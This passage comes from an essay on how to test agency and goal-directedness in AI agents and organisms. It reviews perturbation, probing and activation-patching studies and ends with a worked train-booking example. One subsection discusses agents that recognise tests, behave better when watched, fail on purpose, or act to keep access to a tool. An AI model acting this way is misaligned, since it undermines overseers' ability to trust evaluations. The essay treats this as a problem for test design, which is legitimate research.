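Jia compared an agent with components for handling reasons, memory, constraints and its own commitments to versions lacking some of these components. Jia scored each kind of change separately, again subtracting the rate of unnecessary changes. The table averages the scores over seven collections of prompts, with 57,816 scored responses in all.

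| Version of the agent | Reason | Memory | Veto | Self-continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Without reasons | −0.04 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Without veto | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| None of the four, more random sampling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Removing a component eliminated the corresponding score and left the other scores nearly unchanged, which is the kind of specific effect a causal test is meant to detect. But the prompt also included a rule about the missing component, so the model may partly have been following an instruction to disregard reasons or constraints.

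The self-continuity score is the weakest evidence of the four that the text made a difference, because the right action is A both before and after the change. A program that always chose A without reading anything would score a perfect 1.0 on it and zero on the other three.

### Removing the decisive text

Jia also tested four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using three agent designs and 20 types of task, which gave 240 combinations. Accuracy with the correct state was compared with accuracy under three controls. Removing the structured fields that held the agent's state lowered accuracy in 238 combinations, and the average drop was 55 percentage points. Choosing actions in their usual proportions without seeing the decisive information, to test whether knowing which actions are common would be enough, lowered it in 236, and the average drop was 59 points. Supplying the decisive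 information from a different case lowered it in all 240, and the average drop was 90 points.

A milder edit, which Jia calls an ordinary target lesion, lowered accuracy by only 4 points on average. When Jia removed the decisive information more thoroughly from the prompts of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 3.7%. The milder edit probably left enough information elsewhere in the prompt for the models to choose correctly. If a system behaves the same after an edit to its plan or memory, the experimenter therefore has to check whether it has another copy.

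In a further experiment, two models saw only the decisive field and still chose correctly every time. The field named the right action in all 240 cases, which makes the result less impressive. One field, for instance, stated that the evidence selected action B. Jia had withheld the label used for scoring, but the models could copy the answer from the text.

When the field came from a different case, GPT-5.4-mini followed it 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-max 53.3%. The models acted on the text, but often without checking that it applied to the current case. A harder test would not name the action. If the agent's notes recorded only that the traveller's passport had expired, the agent would have to work out that it should not book an international flight.

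Jia also tested whether a model's sensitivity to the right information helps predict its success on a more realistic task, in which six models had to find the files responsible for 300 reported software bugs. Adding the sensitivity score to other predictors, such as the model's confidence and the length of the bug report, raised the AUC (the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure) from 0.873 to 0.935. The score therefore helps predict performance outside the artificial choices, though this result covers only finding files. In a small trial of repairing the bugs, two models succeeded in one of 100 attempts.

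### Whether a prompt counts as internal state

The flight agent's saved plan is part of its internal state, because the agent relies on that text to carry its plan from one step to the next. Changing "Naples" to "Pisa" in the text therefore intervenes on the state of the whole agent, but for the language model alone, which reads the text afresh at each step, it is a change of input.

Most of Jia's changes are closer to changes of observation or instruction than to changes of internal state, even when the whole agent is treated as the system. The experimenter supplied the reasons, commitments and constraints in the prompt, and the agent had not worked them out or saved them. The results show that actions depend on the supplied text, which is a weaker finding than showing that an agent acts on its own plans. Jia does not claim to have identified an internal mechanism.

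In a stronger test, the agent would write its plan at one step and the experimenter would edit it before the next, keeping the observations the same. The agent might then notice that the edited plan contradicts its other notes and go back to Naples. The plan could still influence the agent's actions in that case, so the experimenter would need to edit the other notes to match or check whether the agent had restored the original plan.

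### Rotated grids and a useless key

Editing text can't show what happens inside a language model between reading a prompt and choosing an action. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model moved towards a goal one square at a time, through small grids of open squares and walls. Its prompt showed the whole grid at every step, so it didn't need to remember anything between moves. Here, "internal state" means the model's activations during a single decision.

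On average, 97.3% of the agent's moves on 7×7 grids were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 78.7% on 15×15 grids. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and goal. These changes don't lengthen the route or add walls, so an agent heading for the goal should do equally well. Across 300 pairs of grids, the researchers found no statistically significant difference on any measure.

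The model may still have favored certain directions. If it tended to move right, reflection would lower its performance on grids with the goal on the right and raise it on grids with the goal on the left. In a random mixture of grids, these effects could cancel out. A more sensitive test would measure the absolute change in performance on each grid and compare it with the variation between repeated runs on the same grid.

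The researchers also added keys. When a locked door blocked the route, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Moves that were not on a shortest path were rare, but 75% of them were towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys help players progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because even for grids with no door it included a long explanation of how keys open doors. Running the same grids without that explanation would help separate the two causes.

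In another grid, two routes were equally short and one passed over a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, but it might have preferred that route anyway. The researchers ran the same grid without the key but did not report how often the model took that route, so the key's effect on its choice is unclear.

### A map that may not guide the model

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict what was in each square of the grid, given the square's coordinates and the model's activations just before it began to reason. The highest accuracy was 75.7%, achieved by a small neural network probe on 11×11 grids. A linear probe reached only 39.1% on the same grids.

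Some of this accuracy may have come from regularities in the grids. In an 11×11 grid, 40 of the 121 squares are on the edge, and in the prompts' examples these are all walls. A probe could learn to label them correctly from the coordinates alone. The positions of the agent and the goal are more informative, and the probe's best guesses for these were on average less than two squares from the truth, even on 15×15 grids.

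The researchers then checked whether the model's wrong moves were correct on the decoded map. For example, if the map put the goal one row too low, moving down might be a mistake on the real grid but correct on the map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

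This percentage needs a baseline, because an unrelated map would sometimes match by chance. In open parts of a grid, two of the four directions often lead to the goal equally quickly. The match was highest in grids with few walls, at 88.4%, and lowest in mazes, at 37.4%, where usually only one direction is right. Shuffling the maps between grids of the same type would show how much of the match was due to chance.

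The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the map. If the probe had recovered the map the model was using, that map should have predicted the model's moves at least as well as the real grid did. Arghal and colleagues point out that they reduced each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and goal, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid. But allowing more positions makes it easier for any move to count as right.

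A probe of the model's activations predicted its next move with 66.5% accuracy after reasoning, up from 41.5% before. Before reasoning, the best probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The accuracy of the map decoded from the activations fell from 75% to 60% during reasoning. These changes suggest that the activations come to encode less about the layout and more about the next move, but probes can't show that the model uses either kind of information.

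### Patching one layer or all of them

To test for a causal link, Arghal and colleagues patched activations between pairs of 7×7 grids. In each pair, they moved either the agent or the goal so that no move was best in both grids. They used only pairs where the model had chosen a best move in both grids, so a failure to switch could not be due to a lack of skill.

None of the 456 single-layer patches changed the model's move. They covered an early, a middle and a late layer, and replaced the activations for the whole grid, for only the squares that had changed, or for the points just before and after reasoning. Patching all layers at once changed the move, but only at the part of the prompt showing the grid or at the last point before the model gave its move. In a control, patching between grids that called for the same move left the move unchanged in all 144 cases.

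The successful patches reveal little about what the model does between reading the grid and answering. Replacing everything the model has computed from the grid is almost the same as showing it the other grid, and replacing everything at the last point before it answers is almost the same as giving it the other answer. Neither result shows that the model uses the map decoded by the probes to navigate, and Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that the causal link is still an open question.

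The model may still use the map even though the patches failed. A language model can hold the same information in several layers and at several places in the text, so changing one copy may have no effect, much as Jia's milder edits had little effect. The researchers could patch groups of neighbouring layers, then shrink the group until the effect disappeared. If patching a small group near the middle still changed the move, they would have better evidence about where the model keeps the information it uses.

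### Steering a Sokoban player

Researchers have had more success with smaller networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. These networks are recurrent, meaning they carry activations from one move to the next, so they can keep a plan while executing it. They learn by trial and error, without being given a model of the game.

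Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on an agent's internal activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the board itself, and their combined predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

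The researchers then designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. To change its plan, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the player had two routes, and another 200 in which a box did. As a control, they added random numbers of similar overall size. The table gives the success rates in percent.

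| Layer edited | Player's route: plan edit | Player's route: random edit | Box's route: plan edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The control matters because random edits also put the network on the long route about 30% of the time in most conditions, perhaps by disrupting its handling of the short one. For the box's route, the plan edit added only about 25 percentage points to the random rate in layer 1, but 76 in layer 3.

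Bush and colleagues had edited only the start of the long route, but in the examples they show, the probes then decoded a plan that continued along it. This is good evidence that the network had formed a new plan. The effect of the "never" edits is less clear. They may have removed the short route from the plan, or they may have made its squares look blocked, so that the network planned around a wall that wasn't there. The researchers could test this by checking whether the edits changed the output of a probe for walls.

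### Single edits on harder puzzles

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a network of the same design on difficult standard levels. Adding a fixed amount to the activations, as Bush and colleagues did, can overshoot or fall short. Taufeeque and colleagues instead made the smallest change that would raise a probe's score to a chosen level *α*:

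*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, *α* − *h* · *p*) / |*p*|²,

where *p* is the probe's list of weights and |*p*|² is the sum of their squares. If the score is 5, *α* is 30 and |*p*|² is 25, the edit adds *p* exactly once and the new score is 30. If the score is already above *α*, nothing changes. For directions, they also set the scores of the other answers to zero.

They compared how well each probe predicted the future with how often editing its information changed the network's behaviour as intended. They measured prediction with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

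| Information | Prediction (F1) | Edits that worked, average | At least one of three alternatives worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted well, but editing the information it decoded had little effect on the network's moves. The network may not use that information to choose its moves, or it may have stored another copy that the edit didn't change. Editing the direction of boxes worked about half the time, so the plan for the boxes does influence the network's moves.

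Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the box edits tended to fail when the push would have left a box stuck. They therefore tried all three alternative directions in each situation and counted a success if any of them worked, which gave the 82.5% success rate. But three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would produce at least one success about 87% of the time, so the higher rate doesn't confirm that stuck boxes explain the failures. Comparing the success rates of safe and harmful pushes directly would be more informative.

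The two studies seem to disagree about edits to the player's direction, which worked in more than 90% of Bush and colleagues' levels but only 7.1% of the time in Taufeeque and colleagues' harder levels. However, the tests were very different. Bush and colleagues offered a second route that also solved the level, and they suppressed the short route at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the plan at a single square, often to a direction that made no sense given the rest of the plan. Running both kinds of edit on the same network and levels would show which difference matters.

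When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. An edit can therefore fail because the network repairs its plan. The experimenter can distinguish this repair from an edit that never had an effect by reading the plan again a few steps later. If the old plan has returned, the network has corrected the change.

### Pacing, and comparing plans

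Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually in the first five moves of a level, even though each step costs points. The decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, which suggested that the network was gaining time to compute. To test this, the researchers made the network stand still for the first six steps, and about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the network made the same moves as before for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

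The studies differ on whether the network compares alternative plans. Bush and colleagues saw it abandon routes that turned out to be blocked and took this as a sign that it evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and found none, so they tentatively concluded that the network improves a single plan without weighing it against others. Both views fit the steering results, because a plan can drive behaviour whether or not the network chose it from several.

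*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how a Sokoban network builds its plan. The network stores future pushes in a particular set of activations for each direction, and extends them square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that do this encode how each push changes a box's position, so they form part of a model of the game. A more demanding test than editing a finished plan would be to alter those weights so that they misrepresent where a push to the right sends a box, and predict which faulty plans the network would then form and follow.

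## What a pass or a failure shows

Suppose an airline permanently rejects the flight agent's booking, and the agent gets the traveller to Rome by way of Naples. To conclude that it is an agent, an experimenter has to assume that:

- a system trying to get the traveller to Rome would look for another route
- no rival account, such as a different goal or a stored rule, predicts the same booking
- the agent would also cope with changes that nobody tried
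- it behaves the same way outside the test
- responding like this is enough for agency.

If the agent instead submits the same booking until time runs out, the experimenter can't conclude from this alone that it wasn't trying to reach Rome. It may have been trying but unable to work out the route through Naples.

### Unable, or not trying

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They had eight language models build towers from three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model had to stack two blocks as high as possible. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. Averaging nine readings would cut the typical error to a third, so repeated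 measurement would help a model build the tallest tower.

The researchers first tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its whole task. A simulation then added errors of that size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded the height of the resulting tower. This gave the result to expect from a model that used its full ability. The score is

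goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full ability − random result).

Two blocks chosen at random from five make a tower averaging 15 centimetres, and the two tallest make one averaging 17.5. A hypothetical model that measures the blocks well enough to average 17 but builds towers averaging only 16 would score (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. Another that measures too poorly to average more than 16 would score 1 for equally tall towers.

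In another task, the models had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. In a harder version, they had to build the towers while the environment sometimes replaced their action with a random one or showed them an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested the models in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and started building anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what its abilities allowed. Much stronger models have since replaced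 all of these, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

The method assumes that models perform as well as they can when they do each part of the task separately. If a model also took too few readings in the separate test, the test would underestimate its ability and its score would be too high. A low score doesn't show that a model has no goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their replies short and finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A high score doesn't require much flexibility, since a thermostat that makes full use of its only action would score 1.

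An experimenter could apply the same idea to the flight agent by testing separately whether another copy of it can tell that the rejection is permanent, list routes that avoid this airline, and book a train. If the copy can do all three but the original agent kept resubmitting the same booking, it is less likely that the original failed because it lacked these abilities, though it might still have had trouble combining them.

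### Which actions were available

An experimenter can judge whether a system chose well only if she also knows what it could have done instead. In an idealised test, a robot chooses from a list of actions, and the experimenter knows how likely each one is to achieve a certain goal. If the robot picks the best action, she tells it that this action will fail and lets it choose again. A robot with that goal should pick the next best action, and so on down the list. She credits it with more agency for each round it passes.

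This test needs a list of the actions available to the system, which has to come from knowledge of how the system works, because its behaviour shows only the actions it took. For example, a stone released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. If it can only roll, it has no choice, but a stone that could also float and always chose to roll would behave in the same way. We rule out floating because we know how stones are made and see nothing in them that could lift them.

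Blocking an animal's path is a rough substitute for telling it that an action will fail. An ant that walks around a barrier to reach sugar may be following the smell as before, without choosing a new action.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) uses the example of a stone that craves cheese in a maze to criticise a measure that credits a system with a goal to the extent that pursuing the goal would explain its behaviour. The stone can't move, so staying still is the best it can do to get the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measure's inventors may already have excluded this case, and that allowing for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory solve the problem. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, the stone's actual, random and best results are all the same, so its score is 0/0, which is undefined. That is the appropriate result,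 because the test gave the stone no chance to show anything.

### Several goals for the same behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that crosses a maze and eats some cheese might have wanted that piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. An observer can always make a goal more specific by adding a condition, and any behaviour that achieves the more specific goal also achieves the original one. They therefore argue that a score only describes how well a system fits the model the observer has chosen.

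An experimenter can reply by running a test in which the goals predict different behaviour, much as Marken separated control of an angle from control of a distance. She could feed the mouse something else until it is full, then see whether it still goes for the cheese. If it doesn't, it was probably not collecting cheese for its own sake. The result is a fact about the mouse and doesn't depend on how the observer prefers to describe its goals. But no finite series of tests can rule out every goal but one. For example, "get cheese" and "get cheese except on New Year's Day" predict the same behaviour in every test before 1 January.

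This uncertainty barely weakens a claim of operational agency if all the remaining goals imply that the mouse's actions depend on where they lead. It matters more for predicting what the mouse will do when those goals conflict. It also affects how we interpret failures, because a mouse that ignores the cheese may be pursuing something else, as were the people who kept pressing keys for snacks they could eat later.

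Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance. They suggest that networks can serve the same goal in too many different ways for a classifier to recognise it.

This is weak evidence against studying internal state. Networks trained separately may arrange the same solution differently, but the experiments that changed the plans of Sokoban-playing networks used the activations of one trained network at a time. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the system. A mouse may be looking only for something yellow, which in its surroundings always leads it to cheese. An experimenter could dye the cheese blue to see whether the mouse still goes for it.

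Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. A claim of operational agency already depends on the chosen goal and perturbations, so it can hold even if most of their argument is right.

### What past behaviour can't predict

Even if observers know a system's goal, they may not know what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much uncertainty this leaves. In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, with the goal of helping as many patients as possible. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works for its current patients. These patients are of five equally common kinds, which neither the AI nor the observers can tell apart.

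| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Does A work? | Does B work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | No | Yes |
| 2 | Unhealthy | No | Yes |
| 3 | Unhealthy | Yes | No |
| 4 | Healthy | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Unhealthy | No | No |

B works for three kinds of patient and A for two, so the AI should prescribe B. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. The AI knows how patients with naturally healthy blood pressure respond, but has no evidence about how the other three kinds would respond once the drug had changed theirs. It might believe that B would now work for 80% of patients and A for 20%, or that B would work for 40% and A for 80%, in which case it would switch to A. Both beliefs fit everything it has seen and done.

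In the table, B works for one more kind of patient with healthy blood pressure than A does, which gives B a lead of 0.2 across all patients. The other three kinds make up 0.6 of patients and might all respond only to A or all respond only to B. The AI could therefore believe that B's total lead is anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. This range includes positive and negative values, so observers can't rule out either treatment.

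Observers could be sure that the AI would not choose A if the new situation were closer to the old one. If 80% of patients already had healthy blood pressure and gave B a lead of 0.3, the remaining 20% could change that lead by at most 0.2, so B would still be ahead.

Bellot and colleagues proved that observing a system in more environments narrows the range of beliefs it might have. But observers can't rule out anything from the AI's past behaviour if it learns only that something affecting blood pressure has changed, not how, or if they don't know how its real goal relates to the one they assume. Partial knowledge helps a little. If, when a patient really gets better, the AI's own measure of success agrees at least 90% of the time, B's lead must be between −0.64 and 0.82.

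These limits apply to what observers can learn before the change. If an experimenter gives patients the drug and the AI still prescribes B before seeing any results, she learns that it expects B to do at least as well as A. New perturbations can therefore help distinguish between rival explanations of the system's beliefs as well as its goals. But a pass is better evidence of how the system will handle changes similar to those already tried than of how it will handle very different ones.

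### A table of stored answers

A system could also pass by looking up the right response in a table. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine to argue against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A model trained on a published test could end up with something like a table of the answers.

A complete table would be enormous. If an agent can receive any of ten observations at each of ten steps, there are ten billion possible sequences. With 20 steps there are 10²⁰. A table that covers only the expected tests can be tiny, so the experimenter should draw perturbations at random from a large pool after the developer has finished the system. If the system can handle a proportion *f* of that pool, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is

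*f*<sup>*n*</sup>.

For *f* = 0.9 and *n* = 50, the chance of passing every test is about 0.5%. Fifty passes in a row would therefore be good evidence that the system can handle more than 90% of the pool. They would be much weaker evidence about changes outside the pool, and would not show how the system produced its responses.

Intervening on internal state can help distinguish planning from looking up stored responses. If a planner stores the fact that trains run from Naples to Rome and the experimenter deletes it, the planner should drop every route that uses that line, including routes it has never proposed. In an ordinary table of responses, the experimenter would have to change each affected entry separately. But if the table's input included the agent's notes, editing a note could simply lead to a different stored response. Correctly predicting many different effects of one internal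 change would be better evidence of planning.

A complete table, if anyone could build one, would have operational agency, because that depends only on how a system responds to interventions. Some people will take this as a reason to reject the definition. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, warn that judging by behaviour alone can confuse imitation with agency. One reply is that somebody had to work out all the right responses before storing them. Much of the flexibility would then belong to the process that made the table, as with the thermostat and its designers.

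### A system that recognises the test

Unlike a thermostat, a language-model agent might notice that it is being tested, for example because an airline has an invented name or its tools fail suspiciously often. It might then take more care than usual, so a pass would be a poor guide to how it books real flights. It might also do badly on purpose, so even a failure by a system with known abilities can be misleading. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. An experimenter may likewise have to work out whether a system failed on purpose or lacks the ability.

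One remedy is to introduce the same fault with and without signs of a test, such as invented company names, and compare the agent's responses. But experimenters can remove only the signs they know about, so an agent that behaves the same in both versions may have recognised both as tests. Another remedy is to introduce harmless faults during ordinary work. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching systems in realistic simulations, though they acknowledge that the results depend on how well a simulation matches real use, which keeps changing.

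A difference between an agent's behavior in tests and in ordinary use may itself be evidence of agency. The agent might behave better in tests because it expects failure to have consequences, or because training has made it cautious whenever a prompt looks like a test. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter could announce a test, telling the agent in some runs that it will lose access to the booking tool if it fails, and in others that nobody will act on the result. An agent that performs better only when told it could lose the tool is responding to the expected consequences of its actions, although its goal may be to keep the tool rather than to reach Rome. If it performs the same in both conditions, it may be acting from habit, or it may not believe what the experimenter told it.

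### Demands for more than the right responses

Some researchers would deny that the flight agent is an agent however many tests it passes. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) point out that organisms must continually counteract decay, make their own chemical components and reproduce. Soto and Sonnenschein think it unlikely that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own. They argue that when a machine appears to have agency, it reflects the agency of the people who made it.

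Having goals that came from outside can't be the whole difference between the flight agent and an organism, because natural selection gave animals many of their goals. But an organism must keep rebuilding itself and the flight agent doesn't, a difference the booking test doesn't measure. Someone who considers self-maintenance essential to agency can therefore accept that the system re-plans and still deny that it is an agent. The claim of operational agency remains true, but it doesn't settle which definition of agency is best.

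Kagan and colleagues propose a different requirement, based on how a system processes information. They divide systems into three classes. A system in the lowest class reacts to its input without any memory. A middle-class system has a memory, but the rule by which it turns input into output stays fixed. In the highest class, the rule *T* itself changes as a result of the system's activity:

*R*<sub>*t*</sub> = *T*<sub>*t*</sub>[*I*<sub>*t*</sub>] + noise,  *T*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *G*(*T*<sub>*t*</sub>, *R*<sub>*t*</sub>),

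where *I* is the input, *R* is the output, and *G* determines how the rule changes after each output. Kagan and colleagues argue that only systems in the highest class can be agents, although belonging to it is not enough.

They want to exclude thermostats, but their treatment of thermostats is confusing. They put on/off thermostats in the lowest class and "bang-bang" thermostats, another name for the same thing, in the middle class. Their simulated "thermostat" switches between two settings on a fixed schedule, whatever its input, so it is closer to the heating timer. Testing a real thermostat would require a separate simulation.

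Their requirement also gives different results from a closed-loop test. Their highest class includes a simulated electronic component that adjusts its own sensitivity to match its recent activity. Its only goal is to keep that activity near preset levels, and it can't choose between ways of reaching a goal. A robot that plans with a fixed algorithm and an up-to-date map could find its way around obstacles, but it would probably belong to the middle class because its rule for turning observations and memory into actions never changes. A language-model agent could belong to either class, depending on whether its accumulated text counts as memory or as part of a changing rule.

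Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, follow the philosopher Donald Davidson in requiring that beliefs and desires cause an agent's actions. In their example, a person turns on a light to reach the fridge because they want to eat and believe the fridge is in the kitchen. Wilson and colleagues build artificial agents with explicit beliefs and desires. One part of the program represents beliefs by estimating the current situation, and another represents desires by specifying which observations the agent prefers.

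Closed-loop tests can provide some evidence of this kind. An experimenter could change what the person believes by moving the food to another room, or change what they want by giving them a meal. The devaluation tests in extinction were similar, but they leave open whether a rat's knowledge of the lever and dislike of the food are beliefs and desires in the full philosophical sense. In a language model, the experimenter would also have to find the states that play these roles. Wilson and colleagues avoid this problem by designing those states into their agents.

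### Whether agency explains anything

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, accept that organisms behave in goal-directed ways but deny that calling them agents helps explain this behaviour. They criticise biologists who treat agency as a capacity of all living things that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Saying that a wound heals because the organism has agency doesn't help anyone predict when healing will fail. An experimenter also can't vary an organism's agency to see what happens, as she could a signalling molecule. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that feedback mechanisms explain how a wound heals, and natural selection explains why organisms have those mechanisms.

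DiFrisco and Gawne also think it is too easy to credit an organism with a goal. Animals reliably die and usually stay in contact with the ground, but nobody thinks these are their goals. They therefore want evidence of a goal beyond the result the organism reaches.

Perturbations can supply some of that evidence. If someone lifts a sleeping tortoise and lets go, it merely falls back to the ground, as the marble rolls back to the bottom of the bowl. If someone protects the tortoise from a predator, it doesn't look for another way to die. In both cases, the supposed goal fails the test.

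In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that DiFrisco and Gawne have made a category error. He sees agency as something to explain, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice, so it doesn't compete with mechanistic explanations. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not which way a particular hare will turn or whether a tired fox will give up. Ball thinks a theory of agency could explain how animals combine factors such as tiredness and settle conflicts between goals. He agrees that some supporters of biological agency have claimed too much.

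Ball's reply justifies research on agency, but it doesn't provide the theory. DiFrisco and Gawne end with a challenge to show what the concept can do for biology that existing explanations can't do better. DiFrisco still objects to the word. He told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that extending it to all of biology risks implying that every living thing has a hidden self-awareness.

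Operational agency avoids part of this criticism because attributing it to a system involves no claim about awareness or about what causes the behavior. It lets us predict, for example, that the flight agent will look for another way to Rome if the airline rejects the booking, and that prediction could turn out to be false. Saying that the agent re-planned "because it has agency" would explain nothing. Someone who knew every detail of the system could make the same prediction without mentioning a goal, but it might take far more work. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, make a similar case for explanations in terms of goals, which can be shorter than step-by-step accounts and can suggest how something might work, although the researcher still has to find the mechanism.

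## A full test worked through on one system

A software agent books trains for a traveller who has to reach another town before noon. It is a language model with tools that search a timetable, show the details of a train, make a booking and list existing bookings. It also keeps notes from earlier conversations. The agent is imaginary, and so are its timetable and all its results. The search tool lists four trains:

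| Train | Line | Arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Coast | 11:20 |
| 8:30 | Coast | 11:50 |
| 8:45 | Valley | 12:25 |
| 9:00 express | Valley | 10:50 |

The agent usually books the 8:00 train. This fits the supposed goal of booking a train that arrives before noon, but it also fits a rival goal of booking the first train listed.

### First on the list

The rival explanation is realistic because list order affects many language models. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models the same search results in two orders. For nine of them, putting the document that supported the wrong answer first clearly increased wrong answers, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The preferred position also differs between models. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that when two tools had equally neutral descriptions, OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the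 first in 80% to 97% of trials, but Claude picked it in 21%.

The experimenter can separate the two goals by moving the 8:45 to the top of the list. An agent that books the first train listed will then arrive at 12:25, while an agent whose goal is to arrive before noon will skip the 8:45. Reordering the rows is therefore a sham perturbation under the supposed goal but changes the booking under the rival goal. The rows must otherwise stay identical, and the traveller's request must not depend on their order. *TrustDABench* (2026) sets both conditions for its own reordered tables.

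The experimenter should record the chosen train's position among the options as well as its departure time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) points out that if two products alternate in first place, an agent that always picks the first will choose each product half the time and seem indifferent between them.

### Predictions for four systems

Before the first run, the experimenter writes down what four simpler systems would do. A fixed script requests the 8:00 train once and stops, whatever the reply. A feedback rule requests the first train listed and repeats the request until it gets a confirmation. A store of learned responses repeats what worked in past bookings. It was trained with deadlines of noon and 11:00. It resubmits after a time-out and tries the next train on the list after a rejection. A planner works down the list to the first train that fits all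 the information it has, and checks the details before paying.

| Change | Fixed script | Feedback rule | Learned responses | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | 8:00 | 8:00 | 8:00 | 8:00 |
| Deadline moves to 11:00 | 8:00 | 8:00 | Express | Express |
| False arrival time for the 8:00 | 8:00 | 8:00 | 8:00 | 8:30 |
| Booking tool times out after booking | One ticket | Two tickets | Two tickets | Checks, one ticket |
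| Coast line cancelled | No ticket | Repeats the 8:00 | Tries the 8:30, books the 8:45 | Express |
| Note edited: traveller reaches station at 8:20 | 8:00 | 8:00 | 8:00 | 8:30 |
| Columns reordered | 8:00 | 8:00 | 8:00 | 8:00 |

**New arrival time.** The deadline is now 11:00, and only the express arrives before then. The script and the feedback rule don't use the deadline, so they still book the 8:00. The store has practised this deadline, so it books the express, as the planner does. To tell the store from the planner, the experimenter would need a deadline and timetable that the store has not practised.

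In the false timetable test, the search tool lists the 8:00 as arriving at 11:20, but today it will arrive at 12:20. The details page, which opens automatically before payment, shows the correct time. Only the planner compares that time with the deadline and switches to the 8:30.

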